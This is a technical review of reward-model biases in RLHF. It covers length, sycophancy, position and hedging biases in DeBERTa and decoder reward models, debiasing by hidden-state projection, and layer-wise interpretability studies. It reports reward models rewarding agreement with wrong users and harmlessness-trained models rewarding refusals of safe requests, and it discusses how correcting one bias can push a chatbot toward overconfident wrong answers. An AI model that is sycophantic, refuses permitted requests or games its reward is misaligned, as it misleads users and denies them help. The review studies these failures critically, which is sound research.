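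The three-point gain from length may well be real, but it would still come from a surface feature, and the model would rank pairs better without judging harm or helpfulness any better. Part of the text-only accuracy could also come from surface features, since the encoder can detect both the length and the kind of conversation from the text.

The toxicity gain is harder to explain. Adding a toxicity score to a model that already penalized harmful replies supposedly raised its accuracy from 72% to 78%. But GPT-4 judged 94.2% of chosen replies and 89.5% of rejected ones to be harmless, and by the formula used for the refusal flag, a perfect copy of those judgments would rank only about 52% of pairs correctly by itself. Detoxify's score is continuous, so small differences between two harmless replies could help rank them, but they would have to do so for many pairs.

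A few further runs could separate these explanations. One would score pairs from the four features alone. Another would give each pair the feature values of some other pair, keeping the procedure and the number of weights the same. Accuracy should then fall back to about 72%, and if it stayed near 83%, the gain would have to come from a flaw. Separate results for helpfulness and harmlessness would show whether length and refusal work in opposite directions. Probing h for each feature would also help test the claim that text representations miss these signals.

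Oprea and Bâra also warn of bias amplification, in which a reward model favours a feature more strongly than people do. Their data show only how the features relate to people's choices. Being chosen has a correlation of about 0.02 with positive sentiment and −0.01 with politeness. To measure amplification, they would need to compare these figures with how often the model prefers the more positive or more polite reply.

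### Accuracy compared with other reward models

The text-only accuracy of 72% is ordinary for a reward model tuned on HH-RLHF, and well above what Kirin's corrected evaluator got from a frozen decoder. *West-of-N* (2024), which proposes a way to generate preference pairs automatically, trained raters on the small test split and measured them on the training pairs. Their average accuracy, weighted by the size of the two parts, is about 66%, the same as plain DeBERTa-base.

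*Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) tested much larger decoders on a cleaned version of the dataset. The cleaning removed duplicates, empty replies, pairs whose chosen reply was toxic, and pairs on which GPT-4's four judgments were evenly split.

| Reward model | Labels | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base, text only | Original | 66% |
| *West-of-N* raters | Original | 64.5% helpfulness, 70.0% harmlessness |
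| OpenAssistant DeBERTa, text only | Original | 72% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa with four features | Original | 83% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Cleaned | 72.2% |
| Starling-7B | Cleaned | 78.2% |
| Starling-34B | Cleaned | 80.2% |

The cleaned pairs should be easier, because most of the close calls are gone. Starling-7B, for instance, got only 70% with the original labels in Oprea and Bâra's text-only test. It would be surprising if an encoder with 435 million weights and four simple features did better on the noisy labels than a 34-billion-weight model does on the clean ones.

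The noise also limits any model's accuracy. If every labeller makes mistakes at the same rate e on every pair, two of them disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Kirin's figure of 25–30% for disagreement puts e at about 15% to 18%, so even a model that always predicted the majority's preference would match only 82% to 85% of the labels. If all the disagreement comes from toss-up pairs, the limit is lower, at 70% to 75%. The actual limit is probably between these two estimates. GPT-4 gave both replies the same yes-or-no labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs, which suggests that toss-ups are common.

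An accuracy of 83% would match or exceed the maximum the labels allow, so at least part of this small encoder's gain probably comes from a flaw in the experiment.

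## Length, agreement and position bias in a DeBERTa reward model

OpenAssistant's DeBERTa, the reward model that scored 72% from text alone in Oprea and Bâra's experiment, relies heavily on length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside four newer decoder reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, three from the Skywork series and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). They also tested for bias toward answers that agree with the user, sensitivity to an answer's position in a list, bias against hedging, and bias toward the style of particular language models. They then tried to remove most of these biases by editing hidden states.

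### One maths question, three answers

For each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Fein and colleagues had a Llama model write 100 solutions. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the same model lengthen the correct solution to an average of 477 words, with instructions to keep the answer the same. A reward model that scores solutions by correctness should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often before and after the lengthening.

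The table gives the percentage of problems on which each model did so, before and after Fein and colleagues removed a "length direction" from its hidden states.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
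| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing when the two solutions had similar lengths, but its accuracy rose to 83.7% when the correct solution was verbose. If correctness had much effect on the score, accuracy would have been above chance in the first comparison, so the gain must come from length or something correlated with it, such as the number of worked steps. The design lacks a fourth answer that is both verbose and incorrect. A model that scores by length should prefer such an answer to the concise correct solution at about the same rate.

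The newer models are much better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, but they have the opposite bias and lose 8 to 25 points when the correct solution is verbose. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they curated training data to remove the preference for long replies. That is plausible, but a small model that nearly triples the length of a solution will also add padding and perhaps mistakes. A good reward model should give those a lower score, so part of the penalty may be justified.

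### Removing a direction

To find the length direction, Fein and colleagues averaged the last-layer hidden states of the verbose correct solutions and, separately, those of the concise ones. The direction p is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

p = (m_verbose − m_concise) / ‖m_verbose − m_concise‖

They then subtracted from every hidden state h the part that lies along p:

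h′ = h − (p · h) p

Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 5) for verbose solutions and (1, 1) for concise ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector p in that direction is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the component along p turns both averages into (0.16, −0.12). Any linear reward head will then give the two groups the same average score, whatever its weights.

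On maths problems like those used to find p, the method therefore closes the average gap almost by construction. It also closed DeBERTa's accuracy gap, but only by lowering verbose accuracy to the concise level, because the model had no underlying judgment of correctness for the edit to reveal.

A more informative test is whether a direction found on maths also works on other text. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of prompt, the edit reduced the rank correlation between DeBERTa's scores and reply length from 0.611 to 0.067, and accuracy fell from 26.4% to 24.2%. Most prompts in this benchmark come with four replies, only one of them right, so guessing gets about 25% and DeBERTa's accuracy was already close to chance before the edit. Its average score for right replies was then only 0.005 higher than for wrong ones (0.514 against 0.509).

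Fein and colleagues conclude that removing biases doesn't significantly degrade accuracy, counting a loss clearly below 5 points as acceptable. This threshold is a meaningful test for the newer models, which scored 70% to 89%, but DeBERTa could have passed it by guessing.

### What it means that one direction carried the bias

The result doesn't show that DeBERTa stores length in one place. With a linear reward head,

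w · h′ = (w − (w · p) p) · h

so removing p from every hidden state has the same effect as changing the head's weights once. (DeBERTa classifiers usually have one small extra layer before the head, so for them the equation is only a guide.) The edit leaves the encoder as it was, and tells us nothing about which layers supply the information about length.

The fact that p works on RewardBench 2 shows that DeBERTa treats the length of a maths solution and the length of a chat reply in much the same way. If the score had depended on maths-specific signs of thoroughness, p would barely have worked there.

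The pooled correlation of 0.611 somewhat exaggerates the problem because it mixes replies to different prompts, and some prompts call for longer replies than others. A reward model only has to choose between replies to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues also sampled 64 replies to each of 512 everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. Within a prompt, the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length averaged 0.168 on these instructions and 0.297 on GSM8K. Using directions fitted to each kind of prompt brought both correlations close to zero.

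When DeBERTa picked the best of 64 solutions that a one-billion-parameter chatbot wrote for each GSM8K problem, the edit raised its accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4%. This gain is useful, but it may simply come from DeBERTa no longer picking the longest solutions, many of which could have been wrong.

Fein and colleagues also tested how well a linear classifier could tell verbose from concise solutions using each model's hidden states. Its ROC-AUC was 0.84 for DeBERTa and at least 0.996 for the newer models, so length was hardest to detect in the one model that strongly rewards it. Similarly, Mendelson and Belinkov found that BERT represented a cue more clearly after training against it. Using probe accuracy to rank the five reward models by length bias would have put them in roughly the wrong order.

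Removing one direction lowered the classifier's ROC-AUC to 0.61 for DeBERTa and to between 0.51 and 0.77 for the other models. So that direction holds most of the easily readable information about length, though some remains, especially in the smallest Skywork model.

### Agreement, position and confidence

For the agreement test, Fein and colleagues took multiple-choice questions on which a reward model had scored the correct option highest, then added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer. The position test moves the correct option around the list in the prompt, whereas Kirin swapped the two replies in a preference pair. The hedging test puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer.

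| Test | DeBERTa | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user when the user is wrong | 63% | 24% to 58% |
| Agrees with the user when the user is right | 60% | 84% to 99.6% |
| Standard deviation of accuracy across positions A to D (maths) | 27.7 points | 7.6 to 17.2 points |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | 9.4 points | 22.6 to 30.6 points |
| Correlation of preferred confidence label with correctness | 0.00 | 0.07 to 0.35 |

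Surprisingly, the second row shows that when DeBERTa had picked the right option and the user then endorsed it, DeBERTa no longer picked it in 40% of cases. Simple flattery can't explain that. More likely, many of its original correct answers were lucky, and an extra sentence in the prompt was enough to change which option scored highest. The 63% figure justifies calling DeBERTa sycophantic, but its agreement with the user depends almost not at all on whether the user is right.

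DeBERTa has a severe position bias. Its standard deviation across the four positions is 27.7 points, compared with about 43 for a model that always chose the same letter. It favours the last option, while the newer models favour the first over the last. Removing directions for the four positions cut DeBERTa's standard deviation to 4.3. When the options were written out in a sentence, the same fix cut its gap between first and last place from 37.2 to 8.7 points on maths, but only from 19.1 to 18.2 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

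Hedging is the only test in which DeBERTa is the least biased model. On maths, Skywork-Llama scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher than the unhedged version in less than 1% of cases, while DeBERTa did so in 27%. Removing the hedging direction raised these rates to 60% for Skywork-Llama and 46% for DeBERTa.

To test stated confidence, Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" to the correct answer to each question, then checked whether the label a model preferred correlated with whether it had picked that answer. DeBERTa's preferred label did not, and no edit strength raised the correlation above 0.04. For Skywork-Qwen 8B, a full-strength edit raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but an edit 1.5 times as strong eliminated it. This kind of calibration fix requires a model that already encodes some information about when it is correct.

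Fein and colleagues also tested for a bias towards the style of particular language models, by measuring how much more likely a reply was under one language model than under a panel of others. DeBERTa's scores had a correlation of 0.18 with resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B and −0.23 with resemblance to Gemma-2-9B. The newer reward models had similar correlations, and all five tended to give higher scores to text that resembled Qwen2.5-7B's. They suspect that reward models learn these biases from replies in their training data. That can't fully explain DeBERTa's correlation with Qwen2.5, because DeBERTa dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed. Text that is more likely under Qwen2.5 may just be tidier or better.

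### Why agreement resisted the fix

Removing an "agreement direction" mostly failed to stop the models from giving in to wrong suggestions. On maths questions, the rate at which DeBERTa gave in fell only from 87% to 79%. On questions it had originally got wrong, correct suggestions helped 25% of the time, down from 61%. If the first rate counts every departure from the right option, the rates after the edit are close to the 75% and 25% that random choice among four options would give. For the AllenAI model, the edit raised the rate of giving in from 76% to 89%.

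Fein and colleagues attribute this to agreement being entangled with useful signals. They trained a classifier to distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with an incorrect one. Its ROC-AUC was 0.49 for DeBERTa, no better than guessing, and at most 0.77 for the newer models. A linear edit can't remove agreement with incorrect users while keeping agreement with correct ones if the two are barely distinguishable in the hidden states.

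The paper classes agreement as a "high-complexity" bias and length as a "low-complexity" one. Part of the difference comes from the goal of each fix. The goal for length was to remove its effect on the score, while the goal for agreement was to remove its effect only when the user was wrong, which requires knowing the right answer. Length would probably have been hard to fix too if the goal had been to reward it only where the extra detail helps.

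The user's opinion is also reasonable evidence for a reward model that can't judge the answer itself, so learning to rely on it isn't obviously a fault of training. The model may learn agreement directly from the labels too. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward with a separate coefficient for each explicit criterion, fitted to preferences from a Gemma model guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted coefficient for sycophancy was positive. One remedy is to forbid coefficients of the wrong sign, but this requires a separate coefficient for sycophancy, which DeBERTa's score doesn't have.

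### Removing one bias can strengthen another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, argues that correcting one bias may only redirect a chatbot's training towards other biases that correlate with it. The team trained a 3-billion-weight Llama chatbot with Skywork-Llama 8B as the reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. With the strongest penalty, replies shrank from 204 to 170 tokens on average. The chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the reward model alone didn't cause these changes.

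Accuracy fell substantially, confidence rose slightly, and agreement with users didn't change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the lower accuracy and higher confidence as substitution. Pressure for brevity may instead have hurt the answers directly, by cutting steps or caveats that had helped, with the extra confidence as a side effect.

Their theoretical result doesn't depend on that reading. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even for someone who knows the true quality of every reply, because the outcome also depends on the chatbot.

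Suppose a corrected reward model scores a plain correct reply 1, a plain wrong reply 0 and a confident wrong reply 1.5. RLHF normally penalizes drift from the starting chatbot, and in the simplest case the optimum is each reply's original probability multiplied by e^score and rescaled. A chatbot that starts with half plain correct and half plain wrong replies ends up 73% correct. With the same reward model and the same benchmark scores, a chatbot that starts with half plain correct, a quarter plain wrong and a quarter confident wrong replies stays at 50% correct, while its confident wrong replies rise from 25% to 41%.

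Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, including Fein and colleagues' method, and found that none was reported in enough detail to rule out substitution. When the five edited reward models each picked the best of 64 replies on AlpacaEval, four made choices that beat those of their unedited versions, after adjusting for length. DeBERTa gained most, with a win rate of 54.4%, while the AllenAI model did worse than its unedited version, at 46.2%. These win rates don't measure whether DeBERTa's new choices were also more confident or more agreeable.

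An older correction, which estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts it, did worse. It cut the average pooled correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, three of the four newer models ended up with a stronger correlation than before, now in favour of short replies, which the pooled figure does not show.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two different chatbots and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with true quality. They also recommend reporting the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction. In one Skywork model, removing the length, position and hedging directions together shrank the average score gap between right and wrong replies from 20.2 to 5.0, with little change in accuracy. Training with the usual penalty on drift would then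 change the chatbot much less, which could be mistaken for a reduction in bias.

### Newer corrections

Most of the newer methods use the RM-Bench benchmark, which includes each reply in three styles, from short and plain to long with Markdown formatting. The wrong reply has the more elaborate style in Hard pairs, and the right reply has it in Easy pairs.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They compared 500 replies with and without Markdown, then set to zero the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. This raised accuracy on Hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points across six Llama-based reward models.

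In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) present a method based on causal inference. They found the neurons whose activity correlated most with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. They then fixed those neurons, under 2% of the total, at their median values, so that their activity no longer differed between replies.

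In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) instead reweight the training data. They estimate how giving each preference pair more weight would affect the losses on RM-Bench, choose weights that should lower the loss on its Hard pairs while raising it on its Easy ones, and retrain.

| Correction | Reward model | Change on Hard pairs | Change on Easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on length | FsfairX, 7B | +30.3 | −28.8 |
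| Zeroed features | Tulu 3, 8B | +10.3 | −5.5 |
| Neurons fixed at medians | GRM, 2B | +1.9 | −0.5 |
| Neurons fixed at medians | FsfairX, 7B | −0.8 | +0.5 |
| Reweighted pairs, three targets | Gemma 2, 9B | +14.2 | −14.0 |
| Reweighted pairs, fifteen targets | Gemma 2, 9B | +10.2 | −5.6 |

A reward model that stops using style should lose accuracy on Easy pairs, because style was helping it there. Reweighting lowered the Gemma model's accuracy on Easy pairs from 87.6% to 73.6% and raised it on Hard pairs from 42.4% to 56.6%, as expected if it relied less on style. Shinoda and colleagues present the absence of this trade-off as an advantage of their neuron method, but the method avoids the loss largely because it changes so little. It added only about 0.1 points on RewardBench pairs where the better reply is the shorter one. The regression overcorrected, leaving FsfairX at 59.6% on Easy pairs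 and 80.1% on Hard ones, so it now penalizes elaborate replies.

A drop on a benchmark the method wasn't designed for is a better sign of damage. Wang and colleagues found that RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and by 4.3 with fifteen.

The feature and neuron methods both locate style information in the early layers of decoders. Most of the features were in layers 1 to 3, although Sun and colleagues searched only layers 0 to 9, where their ready-made autoencoders still worked well. If encoders are similar, freezing their lower layers would preserve these features.

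The correction closest to the length experiment on DeBERTa edits only the reward head. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, find a direction C for each of several attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and change the head's weights to

w′ = w − λ (w · C / C · C) C

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With λ = 1 this is the projection that Fein and colleagues used. The differences lie in how the method finds C, in choosing λ so that ordinary accuracy doesn't fall much, and in deciding for each new dataset which attributes to correct. Over five decoder reward models, Hard accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on average. On a set of human preferences in which style points the wrong way, a Mistral-based model went from 20.3% to 56.1%. That is still not much better than guessing, but it means that a good part of the fault lay in the head, and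 that the last layer held some usable information about quality.

Liu and colleagues also partly answer the substitution objection. They used the corrected Mistral-based model to train two chatbots and to select from their replies, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results. Verbosity and sycophancy fell while quality held up. But the judge didn't rate overconfidence, which rose in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

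*RewardExplainer* (2026) takes another approach. It generates descriptions of a reward model's biases, writes each bias into rejected replies, and fine-tunes the model to keep rejecting those replies. None of these newer methods has a published test on an encoder reward model.

### Encoders, old data or reward modelling in general

DeBERTa is the only encoder among the five models, as well as the oldest and the smallest, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture. Other evidence suggests that its preference for longer replies comes mainly from the data. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found a strong correlation between score and length in a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, using decoders with 7 billion weights. (Its remedy was to train a small second model that learned the length bias, and then discard that model.) Wang and colleagues cite earlier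 work in which people chose the longer reply in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets, and training amplified this mild tendency. Skywork-Qwen 0.6B, the closest to DeBERTa in size, was trained on carefully curated pairs and penalizes verbosity on maths.

The other biases look more general. All five reward models favor some answers that agree with wrong suggestions, and all five score hedged answers lower. Their scores also vary with the position of an answer and correlate with the style of particular language models. The bias against hedging is clearly worse in the newer decoders.

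Encoders also differ in how many surface cues they rely on. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on the sentence-inference task MNLI. They then edited surface cues out of the sentences while keeping the meaning, and checked whether the predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues they tested and RoBERTa on six, although both had the same training examples and nearly the same design. Their search for cues also found surface patterns that correlate with the labels in RewardBench 2, the benchmark used in these tests.

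The newer models penalize verbosity but still pick the correct solution more often than not, because their scores also depend on correctness. DeBERTa's scores for maths don't, so length almost alone determines which solution it prefers. Pan's ModernBERT specialists, which are about the same size, suggest that this isn't an inherent limit of encoders, though style cues may have inflated their reasoning scores too. Training DeBERTa and a decoder of equal size on the same pairs, then giving both the three-answer test, would show how much the architecture contributes.

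## Where helpfulness and harmlessness appear inside decoder reward models

DeBERTa's biases appear in its scores and its last layer. Studies that trace preference through every layer of a network have used decoders, and two differences limit how far their layer numbers apply to encoders.

A decoder's last token has to collect everything the score depends on, so a distinction may become readable there only in later layers because attention needs several layers to gather it. An encoder that averages its hidden states doesn't have this bottleneck. A decoder's hidden states for the prompt are also the same for both replies in a pair, while an encoder's can vary with the reply, so swapping hidden states between the replies changes more of an encoder.

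I expect the differences between ways of measuring depth, and the evidence about what HH-RLHF teaches a small network, to carry over to encoders better than layer numbers do.

### Half the score difference at 90% of depth

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software for examining reward models and applies it to two decoders, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Skywork has an ordinary reward head, while ArmoRM has 19 heads for named qualities and combines their scores using weights that depend on the prompt.

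The main measurement takes the final reward head, w, and applies it to the hidden state at every layer. For a preference pair, the gap at layer l is

gap_l = w · (h_l,chosen − h_l,rejected)

Nadaf recorded the first layer, as a fraction of the network's depth, at which this gap reached half its final value. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 200 RewardBench pairs of each kind (95 for verbosity).

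| Kind of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

In Skywork, the gap typically reaches half its final size only in the last three or four layers, regardless of the kind of pair. In ArmoRM, this happens earlier and at more variable depths, which Nadaf attributes to the model's many heads.

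These depths could also be noise. The measure records the first crossing, so if the final gap is tiny, random variation can push an early layer past half of it. ArmoRM's average final gaps are 0.02 for correctness, 0.05 for verbosity, 0.08 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety, the same order as its depths. Skywork shows no such pattern. The software also defaults to the plain average of ArmoRM's 19 heads rather than the combination that produces its actual score.

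### Layer 8 of 16 in a small Llama

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025), a much smaller study, points to the middle of the network. It compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, neither of which is a reward model. It measured preference by how much more probability a model assigned to the chosen reply than to the rejected one, on 80 pairs from Anthropic's data.

Chaudhury copied the tuned model's hidden states into the base model, one layer at a time. The preference for chosen replies rose most when the copied states came from the middle layers. Chaudhury then used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the gain on each pair from the distance between the two models' hidden states at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient.

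This is weak evidence that preference is represented in layer 8. The coefficient is −0.18, so a larger difference between the models at that layer went with a smaller gain. LASSO also tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the others, and distances at neighbouring layers are probably highly correlated. With a slightly different sample, it might have selected layer 7 or 9.

The copying experiment has another problem if it replaces the whole hidden state of every token. A copy at the last layer would then leave almost nothing of the base model except the step that turns hidden states into word probabilities, so the effect there should be close to the full difference between the two models. Chaudhury reports little effect in the late layers, which would mean that the tuned model barely differs from the base model on this measure. The large effect in the middle layers would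 then come from running the base model's upper layers on hidden states they were not trained on.

### Preferences that are readable from layer 2

Newly trained probes detect preference even earlier. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) studies which tasks a chat model, Gemma-3-27B, prefers to do. These are the model's own choices, a different kind of preference from the one a reward model learns.

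They had the model choose between two tasks at a time from a set of 6,000, including maths problems, everyday requests and harmful ones, and turned its choices into a score for each task. They then trained a linear probe at each of 20 layers to predict those scores from the hidden state at the end of the user's message. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was already about 0.6 at layer 2. It rose smoothly to about 0.83, levelled off between layers 26 and 35 (roughly 42% to 56% of the way through the network), and then declined slowly.

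The correlation at layer 2 may reflect little more than vocabulary, because single words are enough to distinguish a maths problem from a request for malware.

The probes' directions also changed with depth. Probes from neighbouring late layers were closely aligned, but early probes were nearly at right angles to late ones and predicted poorly when Gilg and colleagues applied them to late hidden states. If the researchers had applied only their best late probe to every layer, they would have concluded that preference appears around the middle of the network.

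### Why the depths can differ

A two-layer network with two numbers in its hidden state can reproduce the disagreement. Suppose that after layer 1, a harmless reply has the hidden state (1, 0) and a harmful one has (−1, 0). Layer 2 adds the first number to the second, giving (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The reward head has weights (0, 1), so the final scores are 1 and −1.

| Measurement | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
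|---|---|---|
| Gap between the replies, using the final reward head | 0 | 2 |
| Accuracy of a newly trained probe | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless reply's score with the harmful reply's full hidden state swapped in | −1 | −1 |
| Harmless reply's score with only the first number swapped in | −1 | 1 |

Preference forms entirely at layer 2 by Nadaf's measure, because the information at layer 1 lies in a direction that does not affect the reward head's score. A new probe can use that direction to detect harm perfectly from layer 1. Both results are correct, because the probe can detect the information as soon as it is linearly readable, while Nadaf's measure registers it only once it reaches the form used for the score.

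Swapping a number tests whether later computation uses the information it carries. In the last row of the table, changing the first number reverses the score if the change is made after layer 1 but has no effect on the score after layer 2, although a probe could still read harm from that number.

Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma-3-27B the same two tasks in both orders and copied the hidden state of the token that ends the user's message from one run into the other. At layers 28 to 34, copying the state at a single layer changed the model's choice more than half the time. Copying it at layer 35 had almost no effect, although probes could still read the preference from much later layers.

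Adding the probe's direction to the tasks' own hidden states changed the model's choices at layers 17 to 26. At layer 23, adding it to one task and subtracting it from the other increased the probability that the model chose the task with the direction added from about 1% to about 99%. But removing the direction, even at layer 23, left 98% to 99% of choices unchanged, so the model can also choose without it.

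The same steering mostly failed on Qwen-3.5-122B, even though the probe was more accurate there, with a correlation of 0.946. The swing in choices was about 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. The pilot used only ten pairs, and Qwen has a different internal design, but this is a clear case where researchers could read a preference from a direction but couldn't use that direction to control it.

### Credit and effect in Skywork

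Nadaf compared two of these approaches within the same reward model. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention step and its small network to the hidden state. Apart from a normalization step, the final score is therefore a sum with one term, called a credit, for each of these 64 components. Nadaf then swapped each component's output between the two replies and measured the change in the score.

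On a helpfulness pair, the small networks in the last three layers received the most credit, with 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. The swaps with the largest effects were in the first two layers, with 30.31 for the small network in layer 0, 11.53 for the one in layer 1 and 6.09 for the attention step in layer 0. Across all 64 components, credit and effect had a rank correlation of −0.45. Averaged over three pairs, one of each kind, the correlation was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

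The large effects at the bottom layers don't show that preference forms there, because a swap at layer 0 mixes information about the words of one reply into the other, position by position, and the layers above receive jumbled input. A swap that only transferred one reply's quality to the other should change the score by about the average gap between the two replies, which is 6.4 in Skywork's helpfulness pairs. The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times that gap.

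Swapping the late components had almost no effect. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other parts of the network compensate for a changed component. Redundancy can't explain the result for the small network in the last layer, because only a normalization step and the reward head come after it. That small network may add about the same amount to the score of either reply, in which case its credit is weak evidence about the preference between them. The replies may also differ in length, so that a swap by position misses the last token, the only one the reward head uses.

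Researchers could make all of these measurements on an encoder reward model, but they would face the same problems. One measure could easily place the preference judgment 90% of the way through the network, while a newly trained probe did well at 20%.

### Reward models trained on half of HH-RLHF

The depth at which a reward model represents preferences doesn't show whether it separates helpfulness from harmlessness. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied this by training separate reward models on the helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF, on the harmlessness pairs, and on both. They used six small decoders from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and three random seeds, for a total of 54 reward models. They updated all the weights, so LoRA might give different results.

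Combined training lowered accuracy on HH-RLHF somewhat, and in the SmolLM2 family the drop was smaller for larger models. Compared with the two specialists' average accuracy, weighted by the number of pairs in each part, the combined model scores about 6 points lower at 135 million parameters, 4 points lower at 360 million and 1 point lower at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 family shows no such trend. Most encoder reward models are at the smaller end of this range, so combined training may well lower their accuracy too.

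The specialists' behaviour on benchmark pairs is more revealing. The table gives average accuracy.

| Test | Harmless-only | Helpful-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous request | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Refuse an offensive request | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| Answer a safe request that sounds alarming | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Prefer a strong model's answer to a weak one's | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
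| Prefer a good answer to one that fits a similar prompt | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |

A rule that always preferred refusals would score 100% on the first two rows and 0% on the third. The harmless-only models come close to these scores, so HH-RLHF seems to have taught them to reward refusals with little regard to whether the request is dangerous. It seems to have taught the helpful-only models nearly the reverse. The combined models distinguish requests to some extent, preferring refusals for offensive requests and answers for most safe ones.

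Tanwar and Atanasova interpret the last row as evidence that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to superficially helpful replies. But the harmless-only models also score the better answer lower in 82% of the easy comparisons in the row above. A general bias against full, helpful-looking answers would explain both results, and the models could easily learn it from the harmlessness pairs, where people tended to prefer the shorter reply.

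They also define retention as the combined model's accuracy on the pairs that at least one specialist gets right. Retention averages 0.62 on harmlessness tests and 0.57 on helpfulness tests, which they interpret as limited transfer from the specialists.

Retention adds little information beyond ordinary accuracy here, because when one specialist nearly always prefers refusals and the other nearly always prefers answers, one of them is right on almost every pair by default. For dangerous requests, retention is 0.43 and the combined model's accuracy is 0.42. For offensive requests, both are 0.87.

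### Neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova ranked neurons, the individual units in each layer's small network, by their average activity on the relevant training pairs and called the most active 10% "objective-specific". Setting these neurons to zero had a larger effect than zeroing neurons chosen at random.

In the harmless-only models, it lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised accuracy on helpfulness tests. In the helpful-only models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 5 points. They conclude that these neurons promote one objective and suppress the other.

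The results for single tests suggest a simpler explanation.

| Test | Harmless-only, before and after | Helpful-only, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a dangerous request | 95.8% → 71.9% | 0.2% → 14.1% |
| Answer a safe request that sounds alarming | 5.8% → 32.8% | 91.4% → 70.1% |
| Prefer a strong model's answer | 17.8% → 35.4% | 87.4% → 69.0% |
| Prefer a good answer to one for a similar prompt | 74.3% → 62.3% | 23.5% → 31.1% |

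Every figure moved towards 50%, the accuracy of guessing, and nearly all the other two-way tests show the same pattern. Damage to any important part of a reward model would lower high accuracies and raise those far below 50%, even if the damaged neurons had nothing specifically to do with harm. Scores for both chosen and rejected replies also moved closer to zero, as one would expect from general damage.

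The neurons selected in the harmless-only and helpful-only models overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Choosing the same number of neurons per layer at random gave an overlap of 30%, which is high for chance. If each set contains a share p of a layer's neurons, the expected overlap is p / (2 − p), so an overlap of 30% requires p to be about 46%. The selected neurons must therefore be concentrated in a few layers, perhaps just because activity is generally higher there.

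Even the remaining overlap could occur without the two objectives sharing a representation. All the reward models in a comparison start from the same pretrained network, and a neuron active on almost any text will appear on both lists. The overlap between the most active neurons before any reward training would be a better baseline.

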